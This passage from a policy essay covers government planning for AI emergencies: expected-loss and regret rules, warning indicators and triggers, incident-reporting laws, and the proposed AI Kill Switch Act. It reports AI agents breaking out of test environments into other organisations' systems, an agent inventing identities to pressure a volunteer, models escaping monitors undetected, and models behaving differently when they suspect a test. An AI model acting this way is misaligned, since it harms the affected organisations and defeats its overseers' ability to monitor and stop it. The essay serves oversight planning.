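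Suppose banks repair software flaws within a week, and attackers need two weeks to exploit them. If AI cuts the attackers' time to a day, repairing flaws within a week is no longer enough. The banks might then isolate infected machines automatically and, if that also stopped working, switch to a separate offline payment network. If the network takes three years to build, construction has to start three years before isolation fails. If the best available warning sign would appear only one year before that failure, the government should start building now or choose a fallback that takes less time to prepare, such as larger cash reserves.

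AI policy has few agreed plans for responding when a dangerous model appears. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds that existing efforts concentrate heavily on prevention. An AI company's own safety policy can stop it from deploying a dangerous model, but it doesn't settle what other companies and governments would do next. The paper argues that the likely result is paralysis or improvisation.

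### Choosing across eight worlds

Jake Sullivan, who was US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman apply similar reasoning to American strategy in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long period, whether rivals will find breakthroughs easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing to build the most advanced systems. China is racing in four of the eight resulting worlds, and even among those the best policy varies a great deal:

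| If China is racing and... | Effort to build the most advanced AI | Limits on chip exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is possible and hard to copy | Consider a crash programme like the Manhattan Project | As tight as the government can enforce |
| Superintelligence is possible and easy to copy | Keep research spending high, but build defences alongside it | Useful for buying time, unless China can make its own chips |
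| AI levels off and is hard to copy | Invest steadily, but not at emergency levels | Useful, if they don't hold back American sales abroad |
| AI levels off and is easy to copy | Keep pace with China, and focus on spreading American systems | Of little use, and possibly harmful |

Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the world they think most likely and test each policy against it. Officials should also reduce the damage in the most dangerous worlds, even if they think those unlikely. They need to know which policies work in several worlds, which they can reverse, and which would do harm if they have guessed wrong. The government should prepare a plan for each world, and intelligence agencies should watch for signs of which one is emerging.

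This is a good way to expose hidden assumptions. Two officials arguing over chip exports may really disagree about how easily China can copy American models. But the essay gives no probabilities or costs, so it can't show how much to spend on a world that is unlikely but dangerous. It also doesn't treat whether a superintelligence can be controlled as a separate question. The Canadian workshop's scenarios did, and Sullivan and Feldman say they might add a similar question later. The question matters because a crash programme is much less attractive if nobody can control the result.

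The framework is also about American success. A country without a leading AI company has less use for a plan to win the AI race, but it could apply the same method to different questions, such as whether it would keep access to foreign models in a crisis.

### A worked choice

Suppose a government has three options. It can wait, it can write plans and pay for standby measures such as contracts with engineers it may never need, or it can build everything now, from hardened grids to an offline payment network. The invented figures below are total losses in billions of dollars, including government spending and damage from a crisis. The last column uses the 4% probability from the earlier worked example.

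| Option | Loss without a crisis | Loss with a crisis | Expected loss at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 500 | 20 |
| Plans and standby options | 1 | 300 | About 13 |
| Full build-up | 50 | 200 | 56 |

The expected loss for planning is (0.96 × 1) + (0.04 × 300) = 12.96, the lowest of the three. If *p* is the probability of a crisis, the expected losses are:

- Wait: 500*p*
- Plans and standby options: 1 + 299*p*
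- Full build-up: 50 + 150*p*

Planning therefore beats waiting when *p* is above 1/201, or about 0.5%, and full build-up beats planning when *p* is above 49/149, or about 33%. The earlier range of 2% to 16% falls between these thresholds, so officials at opposite ends of it can still agree on planning. For someone who puts the chance of a crisis at 50%, full build-up is the better choice.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that planning would cut the loss in a crisis from $500 billion to $300 billion, an effect nobody has measured. If planning cut the loss only to $480 billion, its expected loss at a 4% chance of crisis would be slightly more than $20 billion, and waiting would be the better choice. To be worthwhile, planning has to bring the loss below $476 billion, a reduction of about 5%. A plan might well do that if officials have rehearsed it, but probably not if nobody has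 read it.

The case for the full build-up is also stronger if planning is less effective. If planning reduced the loss only to $450 billion, the full build-up would become the better choice at a probability of about 16%, the top of the earlier range. Evidence about whether plans work could therefore matter as much as another forecast of when AGI will arrive.

### Minimising the largest regret

Planners who don't trust the 4% enough to use it can compare regrets instead. An option's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss available in the same future. The smallest loss is zero if there is no crisis, which comes from waiting, and $200 billion if there is one, which comes from the full build-up.

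| Option | Regret without a crisis | Regret with a crisis | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Plans and standby options | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Full build-up | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Minimax regret, a rule associated with the statistician L. J. Savage, selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is the full build-up. Expected loss favours planning because it weights the future without a crisis 24 times as heavily as the future with one. Minimax regret does not use the probabilities, so it selects the full build-up whether the chance of a crisis is 4% or 0.004%.

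The rule has some appeal when the probabilities are little more than guesses. A minister who relied on the 4% and then faced a crisis would have to explain why the country was $100 billion worse off than it could have been. According to RAND's 2003 study, Savage meant the rule for groups that have only a vague idea of the probabilities but have an option whose largest possible loss everyone finds acceptably small. Few finance ministers would consider a $50 billion loss acceptably small.

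The rule's answer can also change when someone adds an option that nobody would choose. Suppose a fourth option is to scrap safety rules and speed AI up, which gains $60 billion without a crisis and loses $700 billion with one. Its largest regret is $500 billion, too high for it to be the rule's answer. But a government that chose the full build-up and had no crisis would now have missed the $60 billion gain as well as losing $50 billion, so the build-up's largest regret rises to $110 billion. Planning's stays at $100 billion, so planning is now the best option under the rule.

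### Sunstein on worst cases

A stricter rule, called maximin, is to compare only the worst outcome of each option and choose the least bad. Here that is again the full build-up, whose worst outcome is a loss of $200 billion, compared with $300 billion or $500 billion for the others. Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, illustrates the rule's appeal with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One choice leads either to $100 or to being shot, and another leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, the second is the sensible choice.

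The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made most sense when people can't estimate the probabilities, care little about what they give up by playing safe, and could face disaster if they chose another option. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic. A plan to keep hospitals running by hand comes close to meeting these conditions, because a government gives up little by adopting it. A ban on advanced AI doesn't, at least for people who expect AI to produce important medicines.

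Sunstein warns against removing the worst case if this would impose high costs, create uncertain new risks or rule out possible "miracles". *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, a 2025 review of climate economics, also finds that maximin decisions are often too conservative. But Sunstein's earlier article *Maximin* (2020) accepts that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify eliminating a worst case that is fairly likely or extremely bad. Advocates of a halt who think disaster is likely can therefore argue from their probability estimates, which critics can dispute, without relying on maximin.

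Some people who can't estimate the odds treat every outcome as equally likely. At 50%, the expected losses are $250 billion for waiting, $150.5 billion for planning and $125 billion for the full build-up, so the build-up looks best. Sunstein calls the assumption of equal odds arbitrary. It is a poor reason to spend $50 billion, because it replaces an unknown probability with a very high one.

A government that has some trust in its estimate is better off choosing by expected loss and using regret to check what that choice leaves exposed. Planning leaves a gap of $100 billion in a crisis, so officials should look for cheap parts of the build-up that would close some of it. If the chance of a crisis is 4%, an extra $1 billion of spending has to prevent about $25 billion of crisis damage to be worthwhile, unless it also has benefits in ordinary years.

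### How the sorting goes wrong

Advocates have an incentive to call whatever they already favour a no-regret measure. None of the three options in the worked example strictly qualifies. Even planning costs $1 billion and returns nothing if there is no crisis, which makes it cheap insurance rather than a no-regret measure. Repairs that cost $10 billion and prevent $12 billion of damage from storms and ordinary cyberattacks would qualify, and a government should make them even if it thinks an AI crisis is impossible.

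Whether a measure is no-regret also depends on its scale. Backup controls at a city's main water plant may be worth their cost in any future, while the same equipment at every rural pumping station may not be. Anyone who calls a measure no-regret should have to describe the future in which it does worst, say how much it would lose there, and name what else the money could buy. Chip export controls would fail this test because they may do harm in one of Sullivan and Feldman's worlds.

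Governments can also act too early and prepare for the wrong technology. Suppose a government spends three years learning to disconnect a few giant data centres, but by then dangerous models can run on thousands of ordinary computers. Its equipment for disconnecting data centres would be of little use, though staff who had learned to investigate AI systems would still be valuable. It is therefore safer to invest early in people and general skills than in defences against one kind of system.

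Rules can go out of date in the same way. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends treating AI rules as provisional and giving institutions the authority to change them as they see the effects. This helps only if institutions use that authority, and firms that have paid to comply with an old rule may oppose changing it. It is therefore better to include a review date in each rule from the start.

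RAND's 2003 study warns that decision-makers sometimes pretend to be adaptive to put off hard choices. A minister who says that restrictions on AI must wait for better evidence may be right, but should be able to say what evidence would be enough, who is looking for it, and whether there would still be time to act once they found it.

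## Setting warning signs and triggers

A minister who promises to act on better evidence has to decide in advance what would count as such evidence. Intelligence services do this with a method called indications and warning, which the United States developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and military build-ups.

Analysts start with the event they fear and work back through the steps that must come before it. For example, an army preparing to invade has to move troops, fuel and field hospitals towards the border. For each step, the analysts ask what an outsider could observe and assign someone to look for it. They also agree on levels of concern, so that the same observations lead to the same warning whoever is on duty.

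A planner can find warning signs for an AI system that copies itself out of the company that built it and resists shutdown by working backward through the steps this would require. The system would need outside computers to run on. To reach them, it would have to get out of the company's network, probably undetected, which would take strong hacking skills. Government testers could measure those skills, the company could log blocked attempts to reach the internet, and cloud providers could look for customers they can't identify. Hacking skill gives the longest warning but is the weakest evidence of an escape, because most systems that could escape may never try.

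### A warning scale for loss of control

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, applied the method to AI for the Institute for Security and Technology, which also ran the April 2025 exercise. They call a behaviour that would be worrying if it occurred an "indicator", and evidence that it has occurred an "indication". Their seven indicators are:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to cooperate
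- manipulating people
- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training
- drifting away from safe behaviour over time

Their scale, slightly shortened, has six levels:

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
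| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on one indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across several real uses, or two or more indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed and harm is spreading on a large scale |

The scale gives officials and engineers a shared vocabulary, but the indicators are too broad to work as triggers. Tkeshelashvili and her colleagues had already found examples of all seven indicators by February 2026. One example was a study that found security flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 files of AI-written code. Human programmers write insecure code too, so a trigger that counted such flaws would go off constantly.

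The levels are also hard to apply. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, puts that summer's incidents at Level 2. OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Anthropic's Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests that should have had no internet access. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), an agent invented online identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code.

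The analysts found three indicators in the UK case: deception, manipulation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. On the scale, two indicators together point to Level 3. Level 4 lists three indicators in one case alongside measurable harm, but it is unclear whether one item on that list is enough. UK AISI found no evidence of harm. Level 2 may still be sensible, but officials could read the same scale and choose Level 3 or 4.

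### From indicators to triggers

In July 2025, Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. The Institute's scale fills part of this gap, but it doesn't specify a government action for any level.

Each trigger also needs someone to watch for it. The thresholds below are invented examples, and a government would need to set its own.

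| Area | Who collects the evidence | First trigger | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company capability | AI companies, with checks by government testers | A model does a month of a skilled AI researcher's work unaided | AI does most of a company's research, and progress doubles in speed |
| Incidents | Companies, victims and the national cyber agency | An agent enters an outside system without permission | Agents keep running after an order to shut them down |
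| Misuse | Government testers, police and intelligence agencies | Testers get past a model's safeguards against biological weapons within an hour | Police confirm that a model gave essential help with an attack |
| Economic disruption | The statistics office and benefits agencies | Unemployment claims in exposed jobs run 20% above normal for a quarter | Claims run 50% above normal in several sectors for two quarters |

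UK AISI already measures how long its testers need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement. If the time fell again, officials would have an early warning of misuse.

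The economic triggers work differently because people lose jobs every month. Bank fraud is also constant, so banks set a tolerable level of losses and escalate when losses exceed it. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach for continuing harms, such as the psychological effects of chatbots. The approach requires a reliable record of normal levels, which statistics offices have for unemployment but nobody has for most kinds of AI incident.

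Before adopting a threshold, planners should check whether the past year's events would have met it. The summer's incidents would have met the first incident trigger in the table several times, so a government that adopted it today would have to act immediately. If officials aren't willing to do that, they have set the threshold too low.

### What companies have to report

Several American states have passed laws that require AI companies to report some incidents, though not all of these laws are in force yet. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

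New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits may be more useful than a shorter reporting deadline, because they give outsiders a reason to look through a company's records.

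The largest gap is that most reporting duties begin only after harm. Gomez and colleagues point out that under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights must be reported only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. They found just one kind of incident that the law covers without confirmed harm, which is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls. The European Union's AI Act also requires harm in nearly all cases. By contrast, countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox, because waiting to see how many people die would defeat the purpose of reporting it.

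It is unclear whether California's rules would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in caused no known deaths or injuries, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the models had also deceived OpenAI. Even then, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it, and the agents finished their work in less than a third of that time.

Gomez and colleagues also found that the laws treat each incident separately. At the peak, the chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. One image might not count as a severe incident, but the total clearly does. EU rules already require banks to count computer failures with the same cause together. No binding AI rule requires companies to report near misses. In aviation, authorities investigate near misses without assigning blame.

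The researchers reached these findings by working through ten incidents with criteria they designed themselves, so the findings can't show how often the laws will miss something serious. But the requirement for harm is in the legal texts, so it doesn't depend on which incidents they chose. Another weakness is that a report to an office in California won't automatically reach the people in Washington who would manage a national emergency.

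### Why a clean test is weak evidence

Officials often learn about a model from tests, and models increasingly notice when they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one UK AISI test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report. The model didn't necessarily behave differently in all of those runs, but a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so officials should be less reassured by a good result.

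Governments should also ask companies how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. In Anthropic's audit of one of its models, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43% of transcripts. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, outsiders can't tell how much to discount the good results.

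Governments should give failed tests more weight than passed ones. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the UK test in which the agent had attacked real people. The earlier Mythos 5 model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think it is in a simulation. A failed test can therefore set off a trigger by itself, but a passed test shouldn't cancel an alarm from another source.

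Officials can't rely on monitoring to make up for this. Developers commonly use one AI system to watch another, as UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. In UK AISI's weakest simulated test environment, researchers asked models to try to break out while a monitor checked only their actions. Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45).

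Monitors still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had expected. A government could therefore also track the monitors' success rate as a warning sign, and require an explanation if it falls below an agreed level.

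### Most alarms will be false

Suppose each quarter has a 0.5% chance of a real precursor, meaning an event that would lead to an AI crisis if nobody intervened. The government's warning system detects 90% of real precursors and gives a false alarm in 2% of the quarters without one. These figures are invented, and 90% is generous given the problems with tests.

Over 10,000 such quarters, we would expect:

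- 50 quarters with a real precursor, of which the system detects 45 and misses 5
- 9,950 quarters without one, of which 2%, or 199, produce a false alarm

Of the 244 alarms, 45, or about 18%, are real. Most are false even though the system is quite accurate, because quarters without a precursor outnumber those with one by 199 to 1.

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common precursors are. If the chance of a precursor were 2% a quarter, about 48% of alarms would be real. People who disagree about how likely AI crises are will therefore interpret the same alarm differently. The day an alarm sounds is a bad time to settle that disagreement, but they can agree beforehand on what response each alarm should trigger.

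Adding warning signs can make false alarms more frequent. If a government watches 20 independent signs, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm per quarter, the chance of at least one false alarm each quarter is about one in three. Officials who receive an alarm about every nine months, nearly always a false one, will soon stop reading them.

### Start with steps that officials can undo

An 18% chance of a real precursor is still about 37 times the usual 0.5%, so ignoring the alarm would be a mistake. But the alarm justifies a cheap response much more easily than an expensive one. If a step costs $10 million and is useful only when the alarm is real, it has to prevent at least $54 million of damage in that case to be worthwhile. A $10 billion shutdown of data centres would have to prevent at least $54 billion.

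If the first alarm triggers a second, independent check with the same accuracy, that check would confirm about 40 of the 45 real alarms and only about four of the 199 false ones. A confirmed alarm would then have about a 91% chance of being real, and the $10 billion shutdown would have to prevent only about $11 billion of damage per real alarm to break even.

The first triggers should therefore start steps that take little effort and are easy to reverse, such as asking the company to preserve its records and putting engineers on standby. Later triggers can start the more disruptive steps. UK AISI did roughly this after its own incident. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring. It had reported the incident in August and could resume most of its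 testing by October 1. If the incident had turned out to be trivial, the country would have lost some weeks of test results.

The second check helps this much only if it is independent. If both checks use the same company's logs, an error in the logs will probably make both wrong. There also has to be time to run the second check. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that at the higher levels AI systems may act too quickly for people to contain them. If a crisis could spread within hours, the first trigger may need to start a stronger response, such as disconnecting one system for 48 hours, then reconnecting it automatically unless the second check confirms the danger.

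### Moving the threshold

People are tempted to move a threshold when a model reaches it, because that is when keeping to it becomes hard. But a company may also have good reason to change one, since early thresholds involved a lot of guesswork and may measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Such updates can make a rule stricter, looser or clearer.

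A government can protect its triggers by requiring that someone other than the person who wants a change approve it. It should publish the old and new wording side by side, with the reason for the change, and keep the old threshold in force for any model that has already reached it. Officials could still correct a bad threshold, but they couldn't use the correction to avoid acting on that model.

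### Relying on the companies for evidence

Gomez and colleagues note that AI developers hold nearly all the early evidence for most kinds of incident and have the least incentive to report it. Even a company that wants to report may not know what has happened. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three break-ins by its models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the search missed some transcripts, including those of a fourth break-in, from January. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

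Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but took about seven months to find the January break-in. A 15-day or 72-hour reporting deadline wouldn't have helped, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't discovered.

Governments need their own sources of information inside AI companies. Wasil and colleagues suggested regular interviews with employees, and auditors who work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. In their loss-of-control scenario, worried employees don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Giving employees a phone number to call and a promise of legal protection would fix much of this at little cost.

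Warnings can also come from victims. Hugging Face detected the intruder in its own systems, largely with AI-based defences, and disclosed the break-in five days before it and OpenAI jointly identified the models responsible. Many hospitals and water companies would have been less likely to notice. Somani and colleagues point out that when anyone can download a model, there may be no developer monitoring its use. Warnings about such models have to come from cloud providers, the police and the organisations under attack.

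## Writing the response plan

The response plan states who in government must act once a warning sign sets off a trigger, what they may order, and who can overrule them. It should be short enough to use at two in the morning. It should name the officials and their deputies, list phone numbers that work without the internet, and include draft orders that cite the law that authorizes them.

### Who declares the emergency

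A government can let either one person or a committee declare an AI emergency. One person can decide faster, since a committee may take the first few hours to assemble, but a committee is less likely to act on a grudge or a misread report. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models?* warns that a shutdown power becomes a political or commercial weapon if too few people hold it, and is useless when it is needed if too many do.

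The choice is easier if the plan has several levels of emergency. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a paper by Zhang and colleagues that has since been retitled, reports that China's guide for generative AI services sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. A government could let a duty officer order a company to keep its records, let a minister disconnect one system for 48 hours, and leave longer or wider disconnections to the cabinet. An order would then need more people's agreement if a mistake could do more harm. The Chinese guide is only a partial model because, according to the paper, China's AI rules so far mainly address harmful content and security failures rather than catastrophes.

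Several departments may also claim responsibility for the same emergency, or each may assume that another is handling it. Wasil and colleagues want the US government to settle each agency's duties beforehand, since an AI crisis could easily involve several departments. Humanitarian agencies had a similar problem after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, and they later chose a lead agency for each kind of work, such as shelter or health. An AI plan could put the national cyber agency in charge of runaway AI agents and the health ministry in charge of an engineered virus. It would still need one official to choose the lead agency while the cause is unknown.

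### Who advises

A standing unit knows the companies and the plan, and can start within minutes. A group assembled for the crisis can include the right specialists, but they may need security clearances, and some will be away. Wasil and colleagues proposed a standing emergency unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers. Chatham House would give national AI safety institutes a formal role in crisis response, because they already test models and have agreements with the leading developers.

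A small permanent team with a list of outside experts is probably the best compromise. The list should include people from several AI companies, where much of the expertise is, but nobody should be the main adviser on an order against their own employer or its closest competitor. Chatham House also proposes rapid-response teams drawn from allied countries' institutes, which would help governments that can't afford many specialists of their own.

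Testers and decision-makers need to be separate but in contact. Companies may be less willing to show their models to a testing institute that can order shutdowns. But if the institute only writes reports, the minister may never read them.

### Powers granted in advance or sought in the crisis

Chatham House recommends preparing emergency powers that take effect under defined conditions. These powers would let officials demand data quickly, temporarily restrict AI systems and activate international channels, subject to judicial limits and strict transparency requirements.

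Lawmakers should pass narrow powers in advance and make the government return to them for anything broader. If they waited for a crisis, they would know what they were dealing with and wouldn't leave a dangerous power on the books for years, but legislation takes time even when everyone is frightened. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks, which was fast for a major law but would be far too slow for a crisis that spreads in hours. Fear also makes it harder to write good limits on surveillance or detention.

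Only mild steps that officials can undo, such as an order to preserve evidence, should take effect automatically. A person who can later be held accountable should decide whether to shut anything down.

A government without suitable powers can also stretch an old law to fit, as the United States did in June 2026.

### The withdrawal order of June 2026

On June 12, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. The company couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order gave no specific details of the security concern behind it. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but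 said the method had exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other companies' models could also find.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the order most likely rested on the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for activities that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent these letters about chip exports to China, but applying one to every foreign user of an AI model was unprecedented. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the move raised legal questions about whether the government can dictate who uses such a model.

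Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that no other department had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require such a review. Ordinary export licence applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Kessler said the government had evaluated the risk itself, and that Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is where such assessments happen. S&P Global (2026) also reports that Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies.

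Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department eventually allowed release to certain trusted partners. The department lifted the controls by June 30, 18 days after imposing them.

The government showed that it could cut off hundreds of millions of people from a model in one evening. But the company obeyed and ran the models on computers it could control, so the case is weak evidence of how well the government could handle a developer that refuses or a system that has escaped. A rule against foreigners was also poorly suited to the danger if anyone could get around Fable's safeguards. Had Anthropic been able to enforce the rule as written, American criminals would have kept access.

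Secrecy may have been justified at first, since publishing a way around the safeguards would have helped attackers. But that risk doesn't explain why the government couldn't later publish a general description of the danger and of what Anthropic had to fix. Anthropic has an obvious interest in calling the problem minor, but the public had little information besides the company's account. A better plan would let the minister act at once and require a second department to review the order within a day or two. The reviewers might have asked whether Anthropic could block foreigners without blocking everyone else.

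### The kill-switch bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would create a power designed for AI. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI as saying that no existing law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. Lieu still wanted Congress to pass the bill before new members arrive in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

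The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to cut off individual users, stop a model from producing output and shut it down altogether. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident", which is any of the following:

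- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction.
- A model does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- A model hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only one of these requires harm, so the government could act earlier than it could if it relied on most of the existing reporting laws. The bill also has a clearer process than the June order:

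| | June 2026 order | Kill-switch bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Stated limit on the response | None made public | It must be proportionate to the incident |
| Who learns the reasons | The company, in little detail | Congress, through a report |
| How the company can object | Anthropic negotiated with the government | Request to the Secretary within 48 hours, petition to a federal appeals court within 60 days |
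| When it ends | When Commerce lifts it | No fixed date |

A company that defied an order could face fines of up to $20 million a day. A company that barely meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its models, so it could hardly afford to refuse. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and might decide to pay the fines. The Secretary also has to give notice and offer a hearing before imposing a fine, so in the first hours the government would depend on the company's cooperation or on a court.

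The bill has a more serious gap, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so the law might not have applied to the event that made many people want it. Exempting a test makes sense while it stays on the developer's own computers, but the exemption should end when a model reaches someone else's.

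The bill also can't do much about "open-weight" models, which anyone can download. Rep. Ted Lieu's office quotes him as saying that the bill as currently written would not affect them. A company can switch off its own service, but it can't recall copies that other people already run. A kill switch is therefore a plan for the largest commercial services, and the government needs different plans for everything else.

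The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that a required shutdown mechanism would become a target for attackers. The Clipper Chip was a 1993 American design for encrypted communications that gave the government a way to read them, and researchers soon found that other people could exploit it. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the bill would leave the switch with the company, which needs some way to turn off its own service anyway, as Anthropic did in June. The article's warning about foreign customers is more convincing. A European power company may not want to depend on a model that Washington can order shut down, and the June order gives it good reason to worry.

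The article also objects that the government would have too much discretion. The definition of loss of control is indeed broad. An AI agent that rewrites one of its own operating rules without permission could meet it, even if the change did no damage. The proportionality requirement helps, but a Secretary who wanted to punish a company could probably find a covered incident in the company's logs.

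### What companies and infrastructure operators must do

The plan should state what a company must do without waiting for an order. OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind for itself after the Hugging Face break-in. Its monitoring tools were to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they had to pause the work immediately, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

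The rule was tested on September 20, 2026, when a research model in training got outside its restricted environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an alert came within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Under the August rule, staff should have paused the run about 45 minutes after the activity began, so they were about two hours late. The *Beijing News* (2026) reports that the team was confused for a time about whether to pause.

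OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models. The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The pause ended on October 1. OpenAI now has a central halt system that, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output should also stop if the halt system itself breaks down.

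This is a real improvement, but the 35 seconds start only once someone has decided to shut the system down. In September the alert took half the time the rule allowed, and the delay came afterwards. A government that wants quick shutdowns should ask companies who is on duty, whether that person may stop an expensive training run without calling an executive, and when they last practised a shutdown.

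OpenAI also judged for itself whether its repairs were good enough to restart. It deserves some credit for stopping valuable work, and it delayed the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model that month because the model "didn't quite meet the bar". But a less careful company could follow the same procedure and restart after an hour. For serious incidents, the plan should require companies to notify the government when they confirm an alert, and give an outside body a say in whether they can restart.

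Organisations that use AI should have duties too. Hospitals, banks and power companies should know which models each of their services depends on, and practise working without them. They should also tell the government in advance which services would endanger people if they stopped suddenly. The kill-switch bill would have officials consider requiring a way to move such services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a range of interventions after a model's release, including emergency shutdown. Slowing a model down or disabling one of its abilities may remove the danger while leaving a hospital's records system running.

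A shutdown can do a lot of damage by itself. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, without any attack. If 200 million people use a model and losing it costs each of them an average of 50 cents a day, an 18-day withdrawal would cost $1.8 billion and a two-day withdrawal would cost $200 million. If only 18% of alarms are real, as in the earlier example, the 18-day withdrawal is worthwhile only if it prevents at least $10 billion of damage per real alarm, compared with about $1.1 billion for the two-day withdrawal. These figures are invented, and an average obscures severe harm to some people, such as a patient whose treatment stops, but they are a good argument for short orders that officials can renew.

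### What the public is told

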